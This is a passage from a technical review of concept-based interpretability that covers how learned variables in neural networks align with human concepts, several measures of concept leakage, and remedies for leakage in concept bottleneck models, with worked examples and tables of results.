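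Marconato and colleagues handle such cases by dividing the variables and the concepts into blocks. Each block of variables may depend on only one block of concepts but can mix the concepts inside that block. Marconato and colleagues also replace the second condition with two requirements. The concepts must be recoverable from the block's average values, and a person must be able to predict how the block changes when a concept changes. Rotating and rescaling the coordinates would normally meet both requirements. A conformal map, which preserves angles but can bend straight lines into curves, is also reversible but may be too complicated for a person to follow.

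The choice of blocks matters because putting every concept into a single block satisfies the first condition automatically, and the definition then depends only on what a person can follow. Marconato and colleagues accept that which concepts belong together is a psychological question.

In a trained network, a block is often a subspace, meaning a group of directions in a layer. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) proposes two kinds of measure for these subspaces. Containment concerns how the subspace represents a concept on its own. Disentanglement concerns whether the subspace represents only that concept and whether erasing it leaves other concepts undamaged. According to the paper, a layer can hold the same information about a concept twice. A subspace may then capture the concept well even though the rest of the layer does too, so it can't be called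 "the" subspace for that concept.

### Concepts that cause one another

Causal links between concepts make the knob test harder to interpret. Suppose M₁ and M₃ represent the temperature of a piece of metal in Celsius and Fahrenheit, and M₂ represents its colour. Heating the metal changes all three variables. Someone who turned only the temperature knob might conclude that M₂ also represents temperature.

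The tester needs to control both the colour and the temperature. If they hold the colour fixed, for example by editing the image, and then raise the temperature, M₁ and M₃ should change and M₂ should not. Marconato and colleagues prove that, under block-wise alignment, once the concepts behind a block are fixed, forcing the other concepts to new values does not change that block.

There can still be a disagreement if the machine has a causal model of its own, with arrows between its variables. There are then two ways to predict what happens when someone heats the metal to 900 degrees:

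- Use the person's causal model to work out the new colour, then translate both temperature and colour into the machine's variables.
- Translate only the new temperature, by setting M₁ and M₃, and let the machine's causal model work out M₂.

If the two routes agree for every possible intervention, the machine's model is a causal abstraction of the person's. The two routes can disagree even when every variable is aligned. Suppose the machine's model has no arrow from temperature to colour. On real images, M₁ follows temperature and M₂ follows colour, so both variables are aligned. But setting M₁ to 900 leaves M₂ at "grey", while the person expects "red".

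Ordinary concept bottleneck models have this problem, because correcting one concept doesn't update the others. This can mislead someone who can't heat the metal and wants to use the model to predict what would happen.

### A test procedure

The definition suggests the following test:

1. Choose the person, or a group with similar training, and list the concepts they would use. Only values that will appear in explanations matter. In a model that sorts apples, "red" has to be aligned but "blue" does not.
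2. Collect inputs in which one concept changes and the others stay fixed, including combinations that are rare in the training data. For concepts that cause one another, hold the effects fixed as well.
3. For each variable, find the concept with the lowest EMPIDA, and set aside variables that barely change.
4. Plot each variable's average against its concept and check that it always rises or always falls.
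5. Repeat the test on blocks for concepts without an order or concepts that share several variables.
6. If users will correct concepts, correct each one and compare the other changes with what the users expect.
7. Show the person new inputs and ask them to predict the variables' values.

The second step is usually the hardest. A program can draw any combination for an artificial dataset, but somebody has to take or edit real photographs, and editing can change more than intended. Testing on a narrow set of inputs can also lead people to give a variable the wrong name. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023), a review, describes neurons in the language model BERT that seemed to encode song titles in one dataset and dates of historical events in another.

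Marconato and colleagues estimate that matching ℓ independent yes-or-no concepts takes about ℓ interventions if the representation is already aligned. If the network has mixed the concepts in a complicated but reversible way, recovering them can take up to 2^ℓ labelled examples. For ten concepts, that is about 10 interventions compared with up to 1,024 labelled examples.

### What the available measures miss

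Marconato and colleagues recommend measuring the two conditions separately, since no common score covers both well.

| Measure | What a high score shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Concept accuracy | The predictions match the labels | Other information in the same variable |
| Linear DCI score | Each variable predicts one concept, with a straight line | Curved relationships that preserve the order |
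| Interventional robustness score, an estimate based on EMPIDA | Other concepts don't disturb the variable | Whether the variable preserves the order |
| Mutual information gap | One variable has much more information about the concept than any other | Order, copies and mixing |
| Rank correlation of distances | Larger changes in the concept go with larger changes in the variable | Some curves that preserve the order |

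Marconato and colleagues suggest the last measure for the second condition, but it can give too low a score to a variable that meets that condition. If a variable stores g³, moving a shape from 0 to 0.5 changes the variable by only 0.125, while the shorter move from 0.8 to 1 changes it by 0.488. A rank correlation between the concept and the variable's average avoids this problem. If positions are evenly spread, the correlation is 1 for g³ and 0 for (g − 0.5)². The linear DCI score is also too low for g³, because a straight line accounts for only 84% of the variation.

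The mutual information gap for concept k is

MIGₖ = [I(M_first; k) − I(M_second; k)] / H(k),

where M_first and M_second are the two variables with the most information about the concept, and H(k) here is the concept's entropy. In dSprites, the horizontal position has 32 values, or 5 bits. A variable that stores these positions in random order gets a perfect gap of (5 − 0)/5 = 1. Two exact copies of the position get (5 − 5)/5 = 0, although alignment allows copies. A single variable that numbers all 32 × 32 combinations of horizontal and vertical position gets 1 for both concepts, even though it mixes them. Marconato and colleagues list this measure as an option for testing the first condition, but the last example shows that it isn't safe to use alone.

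The gap can still show whether training had an effect. *AlignSAE* (2025) uses it to evaluate a sparse autoencoder trained to represent each given concept in its own slot. The average gap for six concepts was 0.173, compared with 0.000 for the same architecture without concept training. For a harder set of 20 relations, the gap was 0.035, compared with 0.004. The training clearly helped, but even for the six concepts, the best slot led the second by only about 17% of the concept's entropy.

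According to Marconato and colleagues, none of the existing measures suits concepts that share blocks or cause one another.

### When a user study is needed

No formula can determine whether a person can follow the relationship within a block, or whether a specialist uses a word the same way as the crowd workers who supplied the labels. People can also misread an explanation made of perfectly aligned concepts if it is too long or they aren't paying attention.

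A language model can do a first check in place of people. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), each named concept has a learned vector, which the researchers convert into the words it favours most. A language model then rates from 1 to 5 how well these words fit the concept's name and description. The training doesn't directly reward this match, so a high rating is some evidence that the vector represents the named concept. But the rating is based only on the name, description and words, so it would miss a concept that becomes active on the wrong texts.

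*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* reports a comparison with human-defined concepts and a user study. The terms people used to tag the new model's concepts were more similar, by up to 0.35, than those for an earlier method. This is good evidence that people recognised something in the examples, but weaker evidence that they recognised the right thing, because people can confuse stripes with grass if the two always appear together.

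### Concepts missing from the list

These tests start from a list of concepts, which may leave out something the network relies on. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to detect such gaps. Its example is someone who believes the Earth is flat and describes every place by its distances to the North and South Poles. This person expects one distance to grow as the other shrinks. But on a round Earth, going deeper below the surface shortens both. Until the person learns about depth, their two concepts seem to behave inconsistently.

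The method trains three models on the same internal values of a pretrained network. A concept bottleneck model provides a direction q for each named concept, and a sparse autoencoder provides a direction d for each unnamed feature. An ordinary classifier shows which directions matter for the task. The similarity of two directions u and v is

uᵀFv, where F is the average of p(1 − p)ggᵀ,

rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. Here p is the classifier's predicted probability of a "yes", g is the gradient of its score (the logit), and the average covers examples near the boundary between yes and no. Two directions are similar if they tend to push the prediction the same way, and directions that don't affect the task count for nothing.

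Two named concepts and an unnamed feature are "frustrated" if the similarity between the concepts has the opposite sign to the product of their similarities to the feature. For example, if the concepts have a similarity of −0.6 to each other and −0.7 and −0.8 to the feature, the product is +0.56, so the three are frustrated. A pair's frustration is the largest absolute value of this product among all features that are frustrated with the pair, which is 0.56 if this is the only one. Parisini and colleagues call this a contradiction, which is a bit strong, because three quantities can all be negatively correlated with one another. The example only violates the simple expectation that two things opposed to a third should be similar to each other.

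In 50 simulations of each geometry, models predicted whether a buried treasure was within a certain distance. Frustration was higher on a round Earth than on a flat one (p = 0.005), while ordinary cosine similarity didn't reliably distinguish the two (p = 0.12). The researchers then created 600 artificial datasets in which they controlled how a missing concept was related to the named ones. When the missing concept opposed the relationships between the named concepts rather than reinforcing them, measured frustration was higher and the bottleneck model predicted both the answer and the concepts less accurately. The ordinary classifier did about equally well in both cases.

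That last result is hard to interpret. If a classifier's score is linear, g points in the same direction everywhere. Every similarity is then 1 or −1, the signs always agree, and frustration is impossible. In the artificial datasets, all the relationships are linear and the noise follows bell curves, so the best possible classifier is linear. The measured frustration must therefore come from differences between the trained classifier and the best one. The treasure task avoids this problem because being within a certain distance is not a linear property.

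The researchers also tried two real tasks. The first was detecting sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines, where the named concepts were positive and negative sentiment and the missing concept was sentiment intensity. The second was telling gulls from terns, where the named concepts were white upperparts and a gull-like shape and the missing concept was a solid wing pattern. In both tasks, adding the missing concept to the bottleneck model reduced the frustration between the other two (p = 0.0488).

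This evidence is weak because the p-values are only just below the usual threshold of 0.05, and they come from ten rounds of cross-validation in which any two training sets share eight ninths of their examples. The researchers also chose concepts that they already knew to form a frustrated triple. The measure can evidently respond to a known omission, but nobody has yet shown that it can find an unknown one. Even if it did, a person would still have to identify the missing concept.

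### Overall similarity between people and networks

Other research compares entire representations instead of individual variables. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* describes the most common approach, representational similarity analysis. Researchers show two systems the same images, measure how differently each system represents the two images in every pair, and correlate the two sets of differences. They can then compare a monkey's brain with a human's without matching individual neurons.

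A popular alternative for neural networks is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let V and W be tables with one row per image and one column per variable, after subtracting each column's average. Then

CKA = ‖VᵀW‖² / (‖VᵀV‖ ‖WᵀW‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result depends only on the products VVᵀ and WWᵀ, which compare pairs of images, and rotating the axes doesn't change these.

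This makes CKA a poor test of whether individual variables match a person's concepts. Suppose the concepts are horizontal position x and vertical position y, which are uncorrelated and each have variance 1. A network that stores (x + y)/√2 and (y − x)/√2 gets a perfect CKA of 1, although neither variable matches either concept. A network that stores x and 10y has one variable for each concept, but its CKA is only 101/(√2 × √10,001) ≈ 0.71.

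Overall similarity can also be misleading when properties vary together in the images. Shape and texture are strongly correlated in natural photographs, so a person who relies on shape and a network that relies on texture can seem more alike than they are.

It is still useful for other purposes. *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 judgments from 1,200 people. Models with more human-like representations performed better on naturally confusing images and new kinds of images, even after the researchers accounted for the models' initial accuracy. This is evidence about a model's general behaviour, but it doesn't show whether a particular variable matches the concept it is named after.

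In *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between "translation", in which one system's representation can be converted into another's, and "concept consistency", in which the concepts themselves match one to one. They found that training for one does not reliably produce the other. On real data, matching only the overall distributions of two systems failed to match individual examples, but adding known pairs for as little as 1% of the data fixed this.

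Dhimoila and colleagues also checked their alignment score against people's judgments. Participants saw the images that most strongly activated a feature in one system and chose which of two other sets came from the matching feature in another system. The odds of a correct choice were 1.5 times as high for features with good alignment scores as for those with poor ones. For example, if people were right 60% of the time for features with poor scores, they would be right 69% of the time for those with good scores. The score therefore reflects something people can see, but the effect is modest.

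Researchers can also derive individual dimensions from human judgments and compare them with a network's variables. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* describes work by Hebart and colleagues, who collected 1.46 million choices of the odd one out among three objects and used them to derive 49 interpretable dimensions for 1,854 kinds of object. This method produces a list of human concepts without first asking anyone to name them, although it pools many people's answers.

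### Shared concepts and human values

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue that people and AI systems need to share concepts before anyone can align the systems' values with human ones. They mention a classifier for which "wolf" effectively meant snow in the background. They also warn that similar representations don't guarantee that a system uses concepts the way people do.

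Their philosophical argument comes from W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". Whenever one is present, so is the other, so adjusting a variable could never separate the two meanings. A name-transfer test can distinguish only meanings that differ on some possible input. This is usually enough in practice, since a variable for "rabbit" and one for "undetached rabbit part" would behave identically.

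*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) shows how ignoring a person's concepts can lead to wrong conclusions about what they want. In one example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the only way to the bakery is through an unlocked building she believes she can't enter. She goes to the restaurant, and an observer who assumes she knows she can enter the building concludes that she prefers fast food.

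A better observer would consider both what Alice wants and what she knows. Suppose she is equally likely to prefer the restaurant or the bakery and, independently, equally likely to know or not know about the building. That gives four equally likely cases, and she goes to the restaurant in three of them. She prefers the bakery in one of those three, so the probability that she prefers it, given that she went to the restaurant, is one third, not zero.

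The researchers tested both kinds of observer on simulated routes through grids. In the hardest scenario, the walker didn't know about some shortcuts and reached the preferred goal in only one of three grids. The simple observer confidently inferred the wrong preference, while the one that also modeled the walker's understanding inferred the right one. When 100 people judged the same routes, their answers were much closer to the second observer's. These experiments support the general argument, but the "concept" in them is little more than a belief about which squares are walkable, and they don't test any method for matching learned variables to concepts.

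### Whose concepts?

Concepts vary between people, so there is no single set of concepts for a network to match. Marconato and colleagues therefore define alignment relative to a particular person, which means the same variable can be aligned for one person and not for another. They also point out that the match need not be perfect, since people communicate well enough with words they understand slightly differently. *Concept Alignment*, by Rane and colleagues, gives the example of "apple", which may make one person think of a sweet red apple and another of a tart green one.

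Researchers have to measure how much concepts vary between groups. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* describes a study of rhythm with 39 groups from 15 countries. Participants tapped back a random rhythm, then tapped back their own version, repeating this until the rhythm settled near a familiar category. Every group had categories near simple whole-number ratios, but the importance of each category varied considerably between groups. Designers may therefore be able to reuse a list of concepts for a new group, but they should check how that group applies them.

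A practical check is to have two people from the intended audience rate the same test inputs. If their ratings of "swelling" correlate at 0.8, a variable that correlates at 0.8 with each person's ratings matches them about as well as they match each other. If their ratings hardly agree, averaging them may produce a label that describes neither person's concept, and the two people may need separate labels.

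Sometimes one person lacks the concept altogether. Young children who watch someone pour the same amount of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one tend to say that the tall glass has more. An adult could easily recognise a variable for volume, but the child has no concept to match it to. An explanation for the child would have to use the height of the juice or teach volume first.

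## Measuring and reducing concept leakage

A concept variable can match its labels perfectly and still carry information about something other than the concept. Suppose a concept bottleneck model classifies photographs of cats and dogs, half of each, and one of its concepts is "fur". Every animal in the data has fur, so this concept should not help distinguish the species. But the model outputs 0.90 for "fur" on cats and 0.99 on dogs. Rounding these values gives "yes" for every photograph, which is always correct and contains no information about the species. The unrounded value contains one bit of information about the species, because any value above 0.95 means the animal is a dog.

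This concept leakage makes the explanation misleading, since the model seems to recognise dogs by their fur. It can also spoil concept correction. If the model has correctly classified a cat and a user confirms that the cat has fur by setting the value to 1, a label predictor that has learned to associate this value with dogs will change the answer to "dog".

### Unfamiliar images

Marconato and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which Mahinpei and colleagues trained a bottleneck model only on handwritten 4s and 5s, with "4" and "5" as its two concepts. Mahinpei's group then showed the model the other eight digits and tried to tell odd from even using the two concept values. The correct values are "no" and "no" for all eight digits, which gives no information about whether a digit is odd or even, but the values the model produced predicted this significantly better than guessing.

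Marconato and colleagues repeated the test with a bottleneck model and with their GlanceNets, which learn concepts alongside an image decoder. They measured leakage as 2 × |accuracy − ½|, which is 0% for guessing and 100% for perfect predictions.

They ran a second test on dSprites. In the training images, shape, size and rotation varied, but every shape was near the centre. In the test images, the shapes were spread out, and the task was to tell whether a shape was close to one corner. None of the learned concepts related to position.

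| Model | Leakage on digits | Leakage on dSprites |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | 28% | 80% |
| GlanceNet without rejection | 30% | 98% |
| GlanceNet with rejection | 2% | Negligible |

A leakage of 28% means the classifier was right 64% of the time. Learning disentangled concepts did not by itself reduce leakage, and on dSprites it increased it.

In their GlanceNets paper, Marconato and colleagues argue that leakage occurs when some factors are fixed in the training data, others vary, and the two groups are statistically dependent. More labels don't help in that case, because the better a variable matches a varying factor, the more it reveals about the fixed ones. This explanation fits the digits, since an image of a 3 can't also be a 4. It fits dSprites less well, because leakage was far larger there even though position is independent of shape, size and rotation.

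Their 2023 paper gives a simpler explanation for dSprites. The encoder had never seen a shape away from the centre, so it had not learned to ignore position. A representation can be disentangled on images like those it was trained on but not on others.

The rejection step is a way to detect such images. After training, a GlanceNet has a typical point in its representation space for each class. It rejects an image that lies too far from all of these points, or that the decoder reconstructs too poorly. A model trained on 4s and 5s might reject a 3 for the first reason and an 8 for the second. The researchers set the limits so that 95% of the training images passed, which means the model also rejects some ordinary images.

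Rejection doesn't remove the leaked information. The GlanceNet rejected about 85% of the unfamiliar digits, and the researchers gave each of these a random answer. If the remaining 15% had leaked at the earlier rate of 30%, overall leakage would have been 0.15 × 30% = 4.5%, so most of the improvement comes from rejection. Rejecting unfamiliar inputs is sensible, but it would do nothing for the "fur" example, where cats and dogs are both familiar.

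### Leakage as extra predictive power

In the 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues give a definition that covers familiar and unfamiliar images. Let M be the named variables and U the generative factors that they should not reveal. Choose a label Y that depends only on U, and set U by intervention, so that it has no causes in common with the factors that M is supposed to represent. Leakage is then

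Λ = max E[log q(Y | X)] − max E[log r(Y)],

where q is any predictor that sees the image X only through M, and r is any predictor that sees nothing. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. In the "fur" example, the best r gives each species a probability of ½ and scores −1, while the best q is certain and right, and scores 0. Leakage is therefore 1 bit.

The paper proves that

I(M; Y) ≤ Λ ≤ I(U; Y).

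If the encoder adds no noise, leakage is I(M; Y). Because of the upper bound, a test can't measure more leakage than the information in its label. Suppose a "shape" variable in dSprites leaks all 5 bits of the horizontal position. If the label only records whether the shape is left of centre, the measured leakage will be 1 bit.

If M contains no information about U, then Λ = 0, so a fully aligned representation can't leak.

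The paper also wrongly concludes the converse, that zero leakage means M contains no information about U. The argument relies on the data-processing inequality, under which processing a variable can't add information about anything else. Since Y depends on the image only through U, the inequality gives I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; U). The paper reverses this inequality, and the journal version repeats the mistake.

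Λ can be zero even when a variable leaks. Suppose the "shape" variable is slightly higher whenever the shape is in the top half of the image, and the label is whether the shape is left of centre. If the shape's horizontal and vertical positions are independent, the variable contains 1 bit of information about position but none about the label, so Λ is zero.

Passing one test is therefore weak evidence that a model is free of leakage. It is safer to test each hidden factor separately, using its full value as the label instead of a summary such as "left of centre". With Y = U, zero leakage means that M contains no information about U. But this requires knowing and labelling the hidden factors, which is rarely possible outside artificial datasets.

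### Scores for trained models

Several scores need only the concept labels and answers that a bottleneck model already has. The oracle impurity score, from a 2023 study by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, measures information about one concept in the variable for another. For each pair of concepts i and j, one small network learns to predict the true value of concept j from the learned variable for concept i, and another learns to predict it from the true value of concept i. The score combines the differences between the two networks' results over all pairs. The niche impurity score instead measures information about a concept that is spread over a group of other variables.

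Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, propose two scores based on mutual information. Let c be a true concept, ĉ the learned variable for it and y the answer. For concept i, the concepts-task leakage score is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)),

where H is entropy. The interconcept leakage score does the same for pairs of concepts:

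ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

For "fur", the learned value has 1 bit of information about the species and the true concept has none, so the first score is (1 − 0)/1 = 1. The oracle score would not detect this leak, because "dog" is the answer and not one of the concepts.

Ordinary accuracy also fails to reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on a version of Shapes3D, changing only how much weight training gave to concept errors. Both models predicted the concepts and the label perfectly. When the researchers replaced all the concept values with the correct ones, one model did as well as a label predictor trained on true concepts, while the other fell 67 percentage points short.

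They used this shortfall to compare the scores. On each dataset, they trained models with different amounts of concept supervision and correlated each score with the shortfall:

| Dataset | Concepts-task | Interconcept | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial table, weakly related concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| dSprites, weakly related concepts | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Shapes3D, weakly related concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
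| Artificial table, strongly related concepts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, strongly related concepts | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Shapes3D, strongly related concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Birds (CUB) | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

The concepts-task score outperforms the oracle score on all eight datasets and is the only score with a statistically significant correlation on every one. The interconcept score outperforms the oracle score on five of the eight, although the paper says that both new scores systematically do so on all datasets.

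Parisini and colleagues also object that the oracle score varies a lot between repeated measurements of the same model, because each measurement trains new networks. The score is also clearly above zero for models they consider free of leakage, namely those that learn their concepts separately from the task and pass on only yes-or-no values. The niche score is very high for these models and tends to fall as leakage rises.

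The oracle score does better on a different benchmark. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* compares several kinds of model by how much their variables reveal about attributes left off the concept list. The rank correlation between this quantity and the oracle score was between 0.81 and 0.90 on four datasets and 0.66 on a fifth. The two studies don't directly conflict, since one measures what happens after correction and the other measures what the variables contain. If users are expected to correct concepts, the concepts-task score is better supported by the evidence.

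It can also miss leakage because it examines one variable at a time. Suppose "fur" actually records whether the background is bright, and "tail" records whether the photograph shows either a dog on a bright background or a cat on a dark one. If backgrounds are unrelated to species, neither variable alone gives any information about the species, and the two are independent of each other. Both scores are zero, yet the two variables together identify every dog.

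The interconcept score's range of 0 to 1 makes sense for discrete values, but the entropy of a continuous variable can be negative, so the score may depend on how one estimates the entropy.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to give concept errors more weight in joint training. The "fur" example shows why this may not be enough. Lowering the value for cats from 0.99 to 0.90 raises the average concept error by ½(ln 0.99 − ln 0.90) = 0.048, and can reduce the error in the answer by up to ln 2 = 0.693. The code can therefore lower the total loss unless the weight λ is above about 14.5. Even above that weight, a smaller gap, such as 0.98 for cats and 0.99 for dogs, could carry the same bit while adding less concept error.

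Parisini and colleagues found something similar in practice. Leakage fell as λ rose but levelled off above zero. With λ above roughly 10, models often learned the task badly or leaked more. Raising λ also helped less when the model passed on raw scores, which can carry more hidden information than probabilities.

**Hard concepts.** Passing on only "yes" or "no" destroys the code in the "fur" example, but the model's mistakes can still carry information. If it wrongly predicts "no fur" for 10% of cats and never for dogs, the rounded value contains about 0.05 bits about the species, while the true concept contains none. Parisini and colleagues are therefore nearly, but not completely, right that a hard model by definition can't leak if it learns its concepts separately from the task.

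Rounding concept scores to yes-or-no values lowers accuracy when the concepts are insufficient for the task. In one test in *There Was Never a Bottleneck*, models had to identify the shape of an object held by a robot arm, using concepts that hardly depend on shape. An ordinary bottleneck model was right 99.9% of the time, and two models that pass on yes-or-no values were right 24% of the time. The lower figure better reflects how useful the concepts are for this task. Rounding also leaves the raw scores unchanged, so anyone who inspects them can still find the leaked information.

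**More concepts.** A longer list of concepts reduces how much leakage can improve a model's predictions, but it requires more labelling. Even a complete list doesn't stop all leakage. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck*, the variables of an ordinary bottleneck model removed 21% of the uncertainty about the viewing angle in Shapes3D. The angle was irrelevant to the task, but training didn't penalize the model for encoding it.

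**Information bottlenecks.** The same study proposes to penalise the extra information directly. For each concept c, with learned variable z, it minimises

I(z; X | c),

the information that z contains about the image beyond the concept itself. In practice, training pulls z towards a fixed target, 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

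In the "fur" example, the raw scores are 2.2 for cats (0.90) and 4.6 for dogs (0.99). The penalty is half the squared distance from the target of 3, so it is 0.32 for cats and 1.28 for dogs, and training pushes both scores towards 3. If a gap of 0.2 remains between them, the noise hides most of it, and the variable contains less than 0.01 bits of information about the species.

A weight γ controls the strength of the penalty. The table compares an ordinary bottleneck model with the strictest version of the new one. Leakage here is the share of uncertainty about unlisted, task-related attributes that the variables remove beyond what the true concepts already remove.

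| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, strict | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm (MPI3D) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| Everyday images (CIFAR-10) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds (CUB) | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals (AwA2) | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The penalty worked completely on the artificial images but only slightly on the everyday ones. Concept accuracy hardly changed. Correcting many concepts sometimes made the ordinary model less accurate, while the new models improved. When users corrected only some of the concepts, versions with a weak or medium penalty usually responded best.

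A model can leak information even when its measured leakage is low. With the weakest penalty on Shapes3D, measured leakage was only 2.5%, but the model still identified the shape every time. The concepts alone allow an accuracy of about 30%, so the variables must have been carrying the shape. The measure didn't detect this because it covered only the colours of the floor and walls.

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, use a different penalty. If Z is the network's internal representation and C its concept variables, they maximise

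I(Z; C) + I(C; Y) − β I(X; C).

The last term penalises all the information the concepts carry about the image, including what they are meant to carry, while the second term rewards any information they carry about the answer, even if it is leaked. In the objective as written, the "fur" code adds 1 bit to both I(C; Y) and I(X; C), so it still improves the objective when β is below 1. Training uses approximations and concept labels, so it may not behave this way, and the reported leakage is substantially lower.

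The method seems to reduce accuracy little, if at all. On the bird dataset, it raised the accuracy of a standard joint model from 70.8% to about 72.7%, and that of a separately trained hard model from 64.4% to about 69%. On a third dataset, aPY, the better of two versions raised a joint model's accuracy from 79.7% to 86.0%, close to the 86.6% of a network without concepts.

The results on animal photographs don't support the paper's claim that the new models consistently outperform the originals. The new version was less accurate in 7 of the 14 comparisons, and its concept predictions were worse in 12, mostly by about a percentage point or less. Higher accuracy also isn't evidence of less leakage, because leaked information can make a model more accurate.

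### The case for leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and a model that leaks nothing will struggle to identify reptiles if its list lacks a concept such as "scales". Since few people will use an inaccurate model, the sensible aim is to control leakage so that it does no harm.

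The paper calls leakage benign if each concept's representation splits into a part C̄ᵢ that a correction changes and a remainder Rᵢ that it doesn't change, and if two conditions hold. Ĉ₋ᵢ stands for the representations of the other concepts.

- Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The remainders contain everything relevant to the answer that the true concepts leave out.
- Localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). What a concept adds to the prediction is in the part that a correction changes.

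To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to training, the error in the answer after replacing every concept with its correct value. If corrections change only C̄, the label predictor then sees the true concepts C and the remainder R. The lowest error it can reach is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

The data determine the first term on the right, so reducing the error means increasing I(Y; R | C), which is the sufficiency condition.

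The main experiment uses the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 attributes. It compares a model that has 500 extra unnamed neurons with a standard bottleneck with separate training, which leaks very little.

| | 500 unnamed neurons, new training term | Standard bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept AUC | 93.7% | 93.9% |

The model with unnamed neurons also responded well to corrections, but it hardly responded without the new term. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights in the two models' label predictors. On average, 4.3 of the 5 were the same, compared with only 2.0 without the new term. Two standard bottlenecks trained from different random starting points shared about as many (4.5).

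An ordinary network was trained with the new term but no concept error, and 22 arbitrary neurons stood in for the concepts. Even more surprisingly, these neurons came to predict their concepts with an average AUC of 81%. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that reading a concept from the place where corrections put it is simpler than storing it again elsewhere.

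This is a strong reply to the claim that leakage always ruins concept correction. The wider case is weaker, partly because the theorem assumes that corrections change only the concept part and proves only sufficiency. If the unnamed neurons stored the species, the new error term would be zero and sufficiency would hold, but the label predictor could ignore every named concept. Only the preference for simple solutions discourages this, and it isn't always enough. On a dataset of scenes with about 20 images per class, Espinosa Zarlenga randomly switched off 75% of the unnamed neurons during training to stop them from memorising examples.

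The comparison of weights has a similar limitation. Five named concepts with weights of 2 total 10, while 500 unnamed neurons with weights of 0.1 total 50. Even if the two models use the named concepts in the same way, the unnamed neurons could still decide most answers. They presumably account for much of the 26-percentage-point gain.

Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that when concepts are missing, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions, but this confuses the prediction with the right answer. A hard bottleneck model computes its prediction entirely from the concepts it displays, so a user can reconstruct the prediction exactly, even if it is wrong. The user can't do this if the prediction also depends on 500 unnamed neurons. The paper is right that a partial explanation is still useful, provided that users know it is partial.

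The defence does not address safety. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leaked information may include accidental clues, such as the background of a photograph, but treats this as a general problem with neural networks. That is true, but many people choose concept-based models to see whether a network relies on such clues. Espinosa Zarlenga also acknowledges earlier evidence that leakage can badly disrupt corrections when the data change, but the paper's experiments don't test this.

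Much of the disagreement is about where the extra information is. Espinosa Zarlenga counts unnamed neurons as leakage, although the named variables beside them may contain none. In the "fur" code, by contrast, the information is inside the named value, so a correction overwrites it. This happened in the paper's experiments on animal photographs with only 9 concepts, where ordinary joint models trained with the new term started out more accurate than the standard bottleneck but became less accurate as users' corrections erased the leaked information.

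Parisini and colleagues give a medical example of why this matters. A model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts. If the model encodes its prediction of spread in "tumour grade", the doctor may see the grade add 5 points to a treatment's score and think the grade explains the recommendation. If the prediction is in a separate, unnamed variable, the doctor can see that the grade added 1 point and something unnamed added 4, which is a good reason to order a scan.

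*There Was Never a Bottleneck* suggests the same arrangement for future work, with strict penalties on the named variables and one extra variable for whatever else the task requires. This would keep most of the accuracy that Espinosa Zarlenga wants to protect without changing what the names mean. The unnamed variable would still need checks for accidental clues, and training would have to prevent the model from relying on it for the whole prediction.

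## When predictions are right but the concepts are wrong

A self-driving car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian ahead. Suppose its designers write this rule into the model and train a network to detect the two concepts using only "stop" and "go" labels. A network that mistakes every pedestrian for a red light still makes the car stop at the right times. More data of the same kind won't correct this mistake, because the rule gives the same output for either concept.

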